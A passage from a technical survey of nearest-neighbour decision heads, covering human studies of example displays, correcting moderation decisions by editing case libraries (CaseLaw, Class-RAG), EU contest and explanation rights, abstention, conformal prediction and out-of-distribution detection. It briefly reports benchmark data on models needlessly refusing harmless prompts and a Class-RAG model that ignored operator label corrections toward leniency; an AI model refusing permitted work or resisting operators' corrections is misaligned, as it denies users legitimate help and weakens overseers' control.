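Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores that the networks use and drew rectangles that could include areas outside the match. These choices may have made the prototypes look less useful than they are. Davoodi and colleagues compared six prototype methods, but in one of their main tasks people chose which of two prototypes was easier to interpret, which doesn't show whether they would catch an error.

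Expert opinions of examples also don't measure whether the examples help people catch errors. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist found about 88% of a ProtoPNet's prototypes for malignant cases acceptable, but only 50% of those for benign cases. This is a reason to fix the benign prototypes, but it doesn't establish how many wrong diagnoses she would have caught with them.

### Text and moderation

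Recent experiments with text have mostly tested answers and arguments written by models, not stored examples, and they also found that people accept the model's wrong answers too often. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw the model's judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse on cases the model got wrong than people with no help. Showing people only the evidence, a debate between two sides, or search results did not have this effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow the AI more often, largely on cases where it was wrong, with no real change in overall accuracy. Both results suggest showing people material they can assess themselves, either before the model's conclusion or instead of it.

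Showing people a second option does not necessarily help them catch more errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw a language model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation for each, on questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but on questions the model got wrong it rose by only 5.3 points, which was not significant. This differs from the bird experiment because the model argued for both answers and some questions required knowledge that most people lack, whereas people can compare two pictures of birds without such knowledge.

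Content moderation raises a further problem because moderators often disagree about the right answer. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved automated decisions. A test of example displays for moderation should report disputed cases separately, because a reviewer who rejects the system's decision may hold the other defensible view. Some stored examples could also have disputed labels, and the display could mark them.

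### What applies to a head swap

These experiments differ in what the displayed examples had to do with the decision:

| Experiment | How the model decided | Role of the displayed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022 | Neighbour vote on existing features | Some of the votes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2023 | Original head, adjusted by a trained image comparison | Some of the images compared |
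| Ford and Keane | Original head | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Prototype head trained with its encoder | Matched prototypes |

Only the neighbour vote in the first row fully replaces the decision head. The tendency to accept look-alikes probably carries over between all of these designs, because people react to the pictures and can't see how the model used them. The exact rates are less likely to carry over, because each model makes different mistakes.

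The swap experiment also used a display that left out neighbours that voted for another species. A screen showing all 20 votes would often include competing examples with no extra work, but not when the vote was unanimous, as it was for about half of the errors in the forest-trail study. In those cases, the system could find the nearest stored example with a different label and show it, marked as not having voted.

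Most participants in these experiments were not experts, and many judged bird species they had never learned to identify. A doctor looking at familiar diseases might notice mismatches that these participants would miss, or might trust a familiar-looking case too quickly. Sessions were short, averaging 13.6 minutes in the ProtoPNet studies. In the two bird experiments and the digit experiment, about half of the decisions were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Reviewers who see one error in a hundred decisions may check less carefully. An operator could measure this by mixing cases with known answers into reviewers' normal work and comparing both rates with and without examples from competing classes.

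## Contestability: correcting decisions by correcting the case library

Because a neighbour vote takes its labels from the case library, an operator can act on a complaint by editing the library, without retraining anything. But a stored case usually votes on many inputs, so an edit that settles one complaint can change decisions about people who never complained.

### Relabelling, deleting and adding cases

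Someone who disputes a decision can object that a stored case has the wrong label, that it should not be in the library, or that a relevant case is missing. The remedies are, respectively, to relabel the case, delete it, or add the missing one. In the earlier example, five stored messages lie at distances 0.10 (harmful), 0.12 (allowed), 0.15 (allowed), 0.30 (harmful) and 0.35 (harmful) from a new message. An equal vote among the nearest three allows the new message by two votes to one, and its recipient complains that it is harmful.

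| Objection | Edit | New voters, nearest first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message at 0.12 has the wrong label | Relabel it as harmful | harmful, harmful, allowed | harmful |
| The message at 0.12 should not be there | Delete it | harmful, allowed, harmful | harmful |
| A similar harmful message is missing | Add it, at distance 0.05 | harmful, harmful, allowed | harmful |

Each edit reverses this decision, but relabelling is the most dependable because it moves a vote from one side to the other. Deleting a message makes the next nearest one a neighbour, so deletion would have failed here if that message, at 0.30, had been an allowed one. An added message counts only if it is closer than the current third neighbour, which is at 0.15.

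Decisions become harder to overturn as the number of voters grows. If 20 cases vote and split 13 to 7, the operator has to relabel four of the 13 to reverse the result. If the vote is unanimous, the operator has to relabel 11. This protects decisions against a single bad label, but someone who proves that one label is wrong may still not change the decision. Deleting cases instead of relabeling them can take even more changes. In the *Wrapper Boxes* experiments, reversing a decision about a toxic statement took a median of 211 deletions.

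### Checking what else an edit changes

If k of a library's N cases vote on each of Q inputs, a stored case votes on an average of kQ/N inputs. With 40,000 cases, 16 votes per post and a million posts a day, that is 400 posts a day. Some cases vote far more often than average, as the most misleading images in the visual memory study did.

Suppose the message at 0.12 was a joke, "I could kill my brother for eating my lunch". A moderator who looks only at the complaint relabels the joke as harmful. That settles the complaint, but the head may now block similar jokes from other people, and the moderator might not hear about those blocks for weeks.

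The operator can find such effects before the edit goes live by rerunning past inputs. Relabelling or deleting a case can affect only the inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Adding a case c can affect an input q only if

d(q, c) < d_k(q)

where d_k(q) is the distance from q to its current kth neighbour. An operator who has saved the vectors and neighbour lists of past inputs therefore needs to rerun only a small share of them. This shortcut assumes exact search and a fixed weighting rule. It would not work for kNNGuard, where correcting one label changes the weight of every layer.

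Software engineers call this kind of test a regression check. After each change, they rerun old cases to make sure nothing else has broken. For a case library, the check should list every past decision the edit would change and include a fixed set of inputs whose labels reviewers have already agreed on. If an edit corrects one decision but makes 30 others wrong, the original label may have been right, or the encoder may be grouping messages that people would keep apart.

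The library also needs an edit log that records the old and new labels, the reason for the change, who requested it, who approved it and which decisions it affected. Without a log, nobody can reconstruct why the system reached an earlier decision once the library has changed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as the ability to alter a past decision. Editing the library doesn't do that by itself, so the operator also has to rerun the disputed decision. The operator can then use the log to find decisions about other people that depended on the same mistake.

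### Evidence that justifies a reversal

A similar case with a different outcome is usually too weak a reason to overturn a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that such a conflict shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the disputed case, so the disputed decision may still be right. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old applicant differently from an 18-year-old, even if the two are otherwise almost identical.

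They argue that a decision-maker should, by its own standards, reverse a decision if the system used wrong information about the person and the correct information would change the result. If a clinic photographed the wrong mole, the remedy is to rerun the vote with the right photograph and leave the library unchanged. A person can also produce relevant evidence that the system never considered, such as the drafts and notes of a student accused of cheating. A neighbour vote cannot take such evidence into account, so a human reviewer has to weigh it.

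Their other ground for contesting a decision is disagreement among equally good models. If 70% of them would reject an applicant and 30% would accept, then at least 30% of the models are wrong about that applicant, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training many models for this purpose could be a burden. A neighbour head makes part of the test easy, because the operator can rerun the vote with other values of k and other weighting rules that are equally accurate on held-out data. In the example of the five messages, two of the four voting rules gave "harmful" and two gave "allowed". If a random sample of equally accurate rules split that evenly, there would be little reason to let the decision stand. However, this test keeps the encoder fixed, so it would miss disagreements that a different encoder would reveal.

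A neighbour vote also lets people contest a decision on the ground that a case in the library is wrongly labelled. As with wrong personal information, the decision should be reversed if correcting the label changes the result.

### CaseLaw and a change of policy

The largest test of library editing comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented CaseLaw, a moderation system that adapts to new policies through changes to its stored cases. They tested it on posts that might set men and women against each other. Such posts often rely on sarcasm or implied generalisations instead of open abuse.

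CaseLaw reaches a decision in four steps:

1. A trained model called NoteCap reads the post, including its images and any speech in its videos. It copies out six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments and adds a summary of the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression.
2. A frozen text encoder turns this structured description into a vector.
3. The system finds the 16 stored cases with the highest cosine similarity. Each case can vote only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold stored with that case.
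4. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

An operator can correct a case that keeps matching the wrong posts by raising its threshold, without changing its label. A case cannot vote on a post if its similarity to that post is below its threshold. Suppose the nearest case has a similarity of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.93, while the next two have similarities of 0.88 and 0.86 and thresholds of 0.80. Only the other two can vote. Lu and colleagues set each threshold by testing how many harmful and how many safe posts the case would flag. Cases with subtle signs of risk get higher thresholds, so that they influence only very similar posts.

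Twenty moderators labelled 50,000 posts as safe, low-risk, medium-risk or high-risk. The researchers used 40,000 for training, 5,000 for setting thresholds and 5,000 for testing. They then introduced four exemptions, including ones for sadness about a break-up and factual discussion of one individual. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of these posts (20%).

The comparison included a fine-tuned language model and *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a system from Meta in which a language model reads retrieved cases and then decides. The table gives precision (the share of posts given a label for which that label is correct) and recall (the share of posts that should get a label that do get it), averaged over the four risk levels with equal weight.

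| System | What it had after the change | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | New labels in its library | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | Not stated | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | Not stated | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Prompted model with examples | Old labels on its examples | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | The original model | 58.8 / 58.8 | 50.3 / 50.1 |
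| Prompted model without examples | Policy information in its prompt | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, so new labels alone achieved almost the whole policy change. This is strong evidence that editing a library works on a large scale.

The comparison with the fine-tuned model is much weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues say that CaseLaw's library received the new labels, but they do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on them or updated the cases that Class-RAG reads. Rough arithmetic suggests that neither system had the new labels. If the fine-tuned model had kept applying the old policy, it would have been right on about 76.6% of the posts whose labels did not change. Those posts make up 80% of the total, so they would contribute 61.3 points of recall. Some of its old mistakes on the other posts would match the new labels, adding at most 4.7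 points. Its recall would then be between 61% and 66%, and its actual recall was 65.6%. The same calculation for Class-RAG gives 63% to 67%, and its actual recall was 66.1%.

If that is what happened, the 17-point gap in recall comes mostly from CaseLaw having the new labels, and retraining the fine-tuned model on them might have closed much of it. The comparison from before the policy change, when CaseLaw led by about seven points, is fairer. CaseLaw's clearest advantage is how quickly an operator can update it, by changing labels instead of training and redeploying a model.

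Updating the labels still requires human work. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 posts available for the library needed a new label. Lu and colleagues suggest finding the affected cases with keyword searches and with example posts that retrieve similar ones, then having moderators check each result. The benchmark already had both sets of labels for every post, so the experiment did not measure how many affected cases such a search would miss.

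### How much depends on the trained extractor

Lu and colleagues call CaseLaw "training-free", but only its policy updates require no training. They first trained NoteCap on 100,000 posts that people had annotated with the same structured fields. The labels did not include risk levels, so NoteCap can stay frozen when the policy changes.

To measure NoteCap's contribution, the researchers took 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts and changed only the text that the encoder received. Based on their recall figures, accuracy works out to 66.7% with the original text of the post, 73.5% with a language model's summary and 86.6% with NoteCap's structured description. The voting method therefore accounts for only part of CaseLaw's accuracy. A platform that embedded the original text of its posts and classified them by a vote among stored cases could expect much worse results on material this subtle.

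A general-purpose model can approach NoteCap's performance if it gets the same structured instructions. On the 5,000 validation posts, GPT-6.1-sol had 80.0% precision and 86.2% recall for safe posts, compared with 85.3% and 89.0% for NoteCap. For unsafe posts, the differences were one to two percentage points.

With the general-purpose models, rerunning a decision for an appeal may also retrieve different cases. When GPT-6.1-sol described the same post five times, the five nearest cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. They never changed with NoteCap. If the cases change, an objection prepared against the original five may no longer apply. An operator can avoid this by saving the original description and reusing it in the appeal.

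### When a language model makes the last step

Class-RAG also has an editable library, but a fine-tuned Llama 3 model makes the decision instead of a vote among the cases. For each prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, so a vote with equal weights would always tie. The model reads the prompt and the four examples, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". It learned in training to follow its answer with a list of the examples it used and an explanation, but in operation it stops after the answer, so a reviewer gets neither.

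Adding cases made Class-RAG better at separating unsafe prompts from safe ones in a collection unlike its training data. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of this separation where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.229 to 0.791 after Chen and colleagues added 1,691 examples from that collection and one other.

Changing the labels in Class-RAG's library reliably changed its decisions only for safe prompts. Chen and colleagues reversed every label and removed the written explanations stored with the examples. A two-class vote over the labels would have reversed every decision. Class-RAG changed its answer for 99.5% of the safe prompts but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's safety training and to unsafe content that it had memorised.

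An operator could therefore easily make this system stricter by editing the library, but might struggle to make it more lenient. That is a serious problem for someone appealing against a wrongly blocked prompt, because the model might still block it after the operator accepts the appeal and corrects the stored label. The test was harder than a normal appeal, because the unsafe prompts were in fact unsafe and the new labels were wrong. Some resistance to wrong labels is also useful if someone tampers with the library. But the operator can't tell in advance whether the model will follow a justified correction.

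The Contextual Policy Engine, described in *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025), stores written policy instead of cases. It retrieves relevant passages from a hate-speech policy, and a language model then decides whether a post breaks the rules, names the rule and explains its answer. The researchers added Trump voters, homeless people and furries to the policy's list of protected identities. On 1,380 test posts about these groups, the system reached an F1 score of 0.972, close to its 0.988 on the standard test.

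Written rules have an advantage over a case library. One added line covered a whole group, whereas the exemptions in the CaseLaw experiment changed thousands of individual labels. A person challenging a decision may also find it easier to argue about a written rule than about 16 old posts.

However, edits to the policy had unexpected side effects. When Willats and colleagues removed furries from the list, the system correctly stopped treating nearly all attacks on them as violations. But it also caught only 86.4% of attacks on Trump voters, who were still protected, down from 94.1%. Removing homeless people lowered the figure to 85.0%. The researchers suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused these drops.

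Editing a case library can have side effects too. If an operator relabels an attack on one group, the new label may count as a vote in the decision on a similarly worded attack on another group. But the operator can trace these effects to particular votes, whereas with a language model they can only guess at the cause.

### Objections that an edit cannot settle

Editing the library does not change what the encoder learned. In the visual memory study, for example, deleting a stored image removed its vote but not any effect it had on the encoder during training. CaseLaw has a similar limit at the extraction step. If NoteCap leaves out the sentence that shows a post is sarcastic, the vector will not reflect the sarcasm, and relabelling stored cases cannot restore that information.

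A person may also accept that every stored label is right but object that the cases are nothing like their own. This objection concerns the similarity measure, which comes from the encoder. In CaseLaw, raising the thresholds of those cases may help, but most neighbour heads have no such setting.

The operator could add the disputed post itself to the library with the correct label. This would reverse the decision if only the nearest case voted, but it has little effect when many cases vote. Suppose 16 cases vote and the disputed label wins by 10 to 6. The new case replaces the most distant one, so the result is at best 9 to 7 and the decision stands. Adding several copies would reverse it, but would also give one complaint several votes on every similar post.

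*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that errors sometimes come from outside a model's internal logic. A person handling appeals therefore needs authority to overrule the vote directly, without first finding an edit to the case library that produces the right answer.

### Privacy and control of the library

People can challenge a stored case only if they, or someone acting for them, can see it. Freiesleben and colleagues note that showing someone the closest real cases raises privacy concerns. A patient should not receive photographs of other patients' moles with their diagnoses, and even without names, the photographs may identify those patients. One compromise is to give the full cases to an independent reviewer and a summary to the patient. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers need an irrevocable right to see the record, and that the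 company running the system should not decide which complaints they may hear.

If a patient withdraws a photograph from the library, its vote is removed too, which could change other patients' results. The operator therefore needs to run the regression check for privacy deletions as well as corrections. If the check finds a problem, the operator can't cancel the deletion and may have to find a replacement case.

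Whoever edits the library also sets policy. In the CaseLaw experiment, new labels changed which posts counted as risky without any change to the models. On a real platform, someone could do the same without announcing a new rule, and users would notice only that their posts had started to disappear. CaseLaw's maintenance procedure keeps earlier versions of labels and lists of affected cases, which would let an auditor reconstruct such a change. Having a second person approve each edit would also help, as would publishing edits that affect many decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for a visible path from individual decisions to changes in policy, which a public edit log could partly provide.

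Edits that are each reasonable can also make the library worse as a whole. People are more likely to appeal a removal than a decision to leave a post up, so successful appeals will tend to add safe cases. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of such an imbalance with the library size fixed at 40,000 cases. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the least common, average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Average F1 fell by a similar amount, to 69.5%, when near-duplicates made up 75% of the library.

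CaseLaw's library is also meant to grow by adding posts the system has already handled, so a wrong decision could become a precedent for later ones. Moderators first check a sample from each batch and admit the batch if they agree with at least 95% of the labels. This safeguard is sensible, but a library of 40,000 cases built this way could still contain about 2,000 labels that a moderator would dispute.

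### Rights to explanation and challenge in EU law

Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about credit scores, but that the GDPR barely specifies what contesting one involves. In their reading, people could claim access to the data used about them and a chance to test the system with corrected data. A November 2025 reform proposal would have weakened Article 22, but a draft compromise among member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a statement by the digital rights network EDRi.

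Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects in listed high-risk areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. A list of the stored cases used in the vote could form part of such an explanation, but the operator would also have to say how much the vote affected the final decision.

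These duties have different starting dates. A July 2026 amendment postponed parts of the Act. The remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and Article 86 is among them. The amendment postponed the human-oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk areas that Article 86 covers (Council of the EU, 2026).

The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. Because of the exemption, it is uncertain how far Article 86 protects people from older systems. Replacing a system's decision head might well count as a significant change. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026), a law firm's summary, a significant change would bring in the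 full set of high-risk duties, including a formal assessment of whether the system complies.

Neither the right to contest nor the right to an explanation expressly requires an operator to correct its case library. A bank could overturn one loan refusal by hand and leave the mislabelled case in the library, where it would still count towards decisions on other people's applications.

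## Abstention: declining to answer when the examples give no support

A neighbour vote always produces an answer unless the operator adds a rule for withholding it. The rule can apply when the neighbours disagree about the label or when they all lie far from the input. Both are useful warnings, but an operator can measure them without replacing the decision head. Abstention is therefore a weaker reason to replace the head than contestability is.

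### Disagreement and distance

Suppose a message is classified as harmful or harmless using the labels of the five stored messages nearest to it. If those five are close to the message but their labels split three to two, the message is ambiguous, because people labelled similar messages differently. If all five are labelled harmful but are far from the message, the message is novel, and their agreement is weak evidence that it is harmful. A reviewer can often settle an ambiguous case by comparing the stored messages, but a novel case may need a new category, so it helps to tell the reviewer whether the message was referred for ambiguity or novelty.

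Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, keep the two measurements separate in a mathematical model of a language model that consults stored examples. They measure agreement by the share of the k neighbours with each label, and closeness by

w(x) = (1/k) Σ_i exp(−d_i²)

Five neighbours at distance 0.3 give w = 0.91, and five at distance 2 give w = 0.02, whatever their labels. The system uses the neighbours only if they improve the prediction by more than a penalty proportional to 1 − w. Otherwise it uses the language model's own answer. This protects against irrelevant neighbours, but the system still answers when nothing in the library supports an answer, so it never abstains. CaseLaw, by contrast, sends a post to a person when no stored case is similar enough.

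Softmax confidence combines ambiguity and novelty in one number. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this causes errors in both directions. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several labelled objects, so networks are unsure which label to give. Scores based on this uncertainty separated those photographs from images of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, as about ordinary photographs.

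The problem also affects text. The researchers took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another and set thresholds that accepted 95% of its usual inputs. The same thresholds accepted more than 92% of inputs from a different task, judging whether a sentence answers a question. The model's labels don't fit that task, so it should have declined nearly all of those inputs.

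### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

The classifier that Papernot and McDaniel built in 2018 replaces softmax confidence with a comparison between the new input and past cases:

1. The operator runs the training examples through the network and stores their vectors at every layer.
2. For a new input, the system finds the k nearest stored vectors at each layer and collects their labels.
3. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
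4. It compares this count with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. The share of calibration counts that are at least as high is the label's p-value.
5. It answers with the label that has the highest p-value. That p-value is the answer's credibility, and one minus the second-highest p-value is its confidence.

Suppose the network has two layers and k is 5, so the input has ten neighbours. Seven belong to class A and three to class B, which gives A a nonconformity of 3 and B a nonconformity of 7. Of 20 calibration examples, six have a nonconformity of 3 or more and one has a nonconformity of 7 or more. The p-values are 6/20 = 0.30 for A and 1/20 = 0.05 for B, so the system answers A with credibility 0.30 and confidence 0.95. The high confidence means B is a poor alternative. The lower credibility means only 30% of the calibration examples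 had as little support as this input or less.

If the neighbours split five to five and three calibration counts are 5 or more, both p-values are 0.15. Credibility is then low because the input is ambiguous. If all ten neighbours belong to A, A's nonconformity is zero, every calibration count is at least that high, and credibility is 1.00, however far away the neighbours are, because the method counts labels and ignores distances. It can detect a novel input only if the neighbours' labels are mixed or change from layer to layer.

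Unfamiliar images often do have mixed neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel trained one network on handwritten digits and another on house numbers, then gave them images they had not been trained to recognise:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Average credibility | Average softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
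| House numbers | Objects and animals | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The paper's summary reports credibility below 10% on unfamiliar images, compared with 20% to 50% for softmax confidence, but credibility was that low only for the network trained on handwritten digits. The averages may also exaggerate credibility's advantage. On ordinary test images, softmax confidence was almost always above 80%, while credibility for house numbers was spread across the whole range, so a threshold low enough to accept most ordinary house numbers would also accept some unfamiliar images. Comparing the AUROC of each score would have been better.

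The method changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on three datasets. Papernot and McDaniel also hoped it would resist deliberate attacks, but later work cast doubt on this. Even in their own tests, an attack designed for the method succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, although it often changed the images visibly.

### What calibration guarantees

The comparison with a calibration set comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn almost any score into a statement with a known error rate. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the guarantee and its main assumption, which is that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Under this assumption, the labels with p-values above α include the true label with probability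 at least 1 − α.

For the guarantee to hold exactly, the p-value has to count the new input as well:

p = (1 + number of calibration counts at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration examples. The 2018 formula leaves out both ones. In the example above, the correction raises B's p-value from 0.05 to 2/21, or 0.095, so at α = 0.05 B would remain a possible label instead of being ruled out. With the 750 calibration images that Papernot and McDaniel used for digits, the difference is negligible.

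An operator who withholds every answer with a credibility of 5% or less will withhold, on average, at most 5% of answers to ordinary inputs. Credibility is the highest p-value of any label, so it is never below the true label's p-value, which is 5% or less for at most 5% of ordinary inputs. The guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of the remaining answers are right, or that the rule detects any particular share of unfamiliar inputs, since withholding a random 5% of answers would also satisfy it. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that a method can meet its conformal target perfectly and still rank its uncertain cases arbitrarily.

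The average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose a service receives 900 short prompts and 100 long ones, and declines to answer 2% of the short prompts and 32% of the long ones. It declines 50 of the 1,000 prompts, or 5% overall, but serves users with long prompts badly. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, note that no method can use a finite sample to give an exact guarantee for every possible input. Their method can give one for each of several groups chosen in advance, such as prompts of different lengths.

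Changes over time break the exchangeability assumption. Barber and colleagues tested a standard conformal method on records of electricity use in Australia. Its intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time, but over a long stretch they did so far less often. Giving more weight to recent examples kept the rate close to 90%. An operator whose inputs change gradually could do the same, or recalibrate regularly.

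The calibration set may contain unfamiliar examples that nobody noticed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that this usually makes the test raise fewer false alarms than intended. However, the system is also likely to miss more of the inputs it should flag.

### Distance to the nearest examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measure novelty directly. They scale every vector to length one and calculate the distance from the new input z to its kth nearest stored vector:

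r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

The system treats the input as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The operator needs neither unfamiliar examples nor labels for the stored vectors. Without the scaling, the share of unfamiliar images that passed was about 61 percentage points higher, because familiar images tend to have longer vectors, which can lie far apart.

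On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the distance score had an average AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.909 for softmax confidence. On a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on ImageNet, it scored 0.844, compared with 0.820 for softmax. But the energy score, which also comes from the original head, did better than both, at 0.862. It is log Σ_c exp(s_c), where s_c is the head's score for class c. Unlike the softmax probabilities, it rises when every class score rises by the same amount, so it keeps information that softmax discards.

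Sun and colleagues raised the ImageNet AUROC to 0.909 by using an encoder trained to pull images of the same class together, and to 0.938 by also capping unusually large entries in the vectors. An operator who has to keep an ordinary encoder can expect something closer to 0.844. With that encoder, AUROC also varied with the type of unfamiliar image, and was 0.974 for textures but 0.741 for photographs of places.

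Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why distance and the original head's confidence can complement each other. If a network knows cats and dogs, a fox may lie between them, close to both. Distance is then a poor warning, but the head's confidence may be low. An input far from all the training data may have the opposite pattern. Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the two signals:

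s(x) × (1/k) Σ_i s_i cos(z, z_i)

where s(x) is the input's energy score, s_i is the energy score of stored example i, and cos is cosine similarity. The k stored examples are those with the highest values of s_i cos(z, z_i). Across four networks trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC works out to 0.905 for NNGuide, 0.862 for distance alone and 0.854 for energy alone. The network keeps its original head throughout.

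### Newer benchmarks

Distance alone has done less well in a broader comparison. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tested 16 existing detectors and their own on five networks, each with eight sets of unfamiliar images. These are average AUROCs for four of the methods:

| Network and training data | Softmax | Neighbour distance | NNGuide | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.821 |
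| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.744 | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.859 | 0.867 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.799 | 0.448 | 0.800 | 0.843 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.836 | 0.888 | 0.907 |

With ViT-B, neighbour distance was worse than guessing, partly because the ImageNet tests used a library of only 1% of the training images. The full library raised ViT-B's score to 0.778, but a 10% library lowered it to 0.370. Sun and colleagues had found that 1% worked as well as the full library with ResNet-50, but an operator can't rely on that result for other networks. Even with full libraries, neighbour distance averaged 0.811 on the three ImageNet networks, compared with 0.812 for softmax.

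Yang and colleagues blame hubness, where a few stored vectors become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, including unfamiliar ones. CORE avoids the neighbour search. It removes the part of the input's vector that points along the original head's weights for the predicted class, measures how closely the rest matches the usual direction for that class, and adds the result to the energy score. Both the measurement and the energy score need the original head's weights, so an operator who replaces the head should keep a copy of them.

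The encoder matters a lot here, as it does for accuracy. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.922 for neighbour distance with DINOv2, against 0.847 for the head's highest class score. Distance helps much less when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. On three such tests in *RankOOD* (2025), distance averaged 0.841 and softmax 0.839.

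Which method works can also depend on the type of disturbance. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested Mahalanobis distance to class averages on recordings of brain activity. This method beat scores based on the network's predictions when the researchers shuffled the recording channels, but was worse than guessing when they filtered out low frequencies. A hospital would need to test methods on the faults its own equipment produces.

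### Unusual prompts

A distance-based rule can also screen prompts using only safe examples. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 safe prompts and turned each into vectors with three sentence encoders. For each new prompt, their system calculates four neighbour-based measures per encoder. One measure counts the safe prompts that are no farther from the new prompt than from their own kth nearest neighbour. A statistical model fitted only to safe prompts then scores how unusual the measures are.

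The researchers set the threshold to detect 95% of the harmful texts in each benchmark. On two collections of offensive and hateful posts, the system wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best alternative. These figures probably overstate its ability to recognise harm, because the safe prompts were instructions for a chatbot and the harmful texts were tweets. The system could have separated them largely by style, and might have flagged harmless tweets too.

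A better test is OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer needless refusals on it than with traditional methods. However, a rule of this kind detects unusual prompts, so it may miss a harmful request whose everyday wording places it close to safe ones. The system runs beside the language model, so it doesn't require replacing the decision head either, and it adds less than 6% to the running time.

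### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system answers fewer inputs. Suppose a model answers 1,000 inputs and gets 100 wrong. The 800 answers with the highest scores include 40 errors, and the top 500 include 10. The error rate is then 10% at full coverage, 5% at 80% coverage and 2% at 50% coverage. An operator can use the curve to choose the lowest threshold that gives an acceptable error rate. (Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" differently, for the chance that a set of possible answers includes the true one.)

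When a few neighbours vote with equal weight, many inputs get the same vote count, so the curve is coarse. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that some software puts tied inputs in an arbitrary order, which adds noise to the curve. Someone comparing a vote with a softmax head should treat all inputs with the same count as one step.

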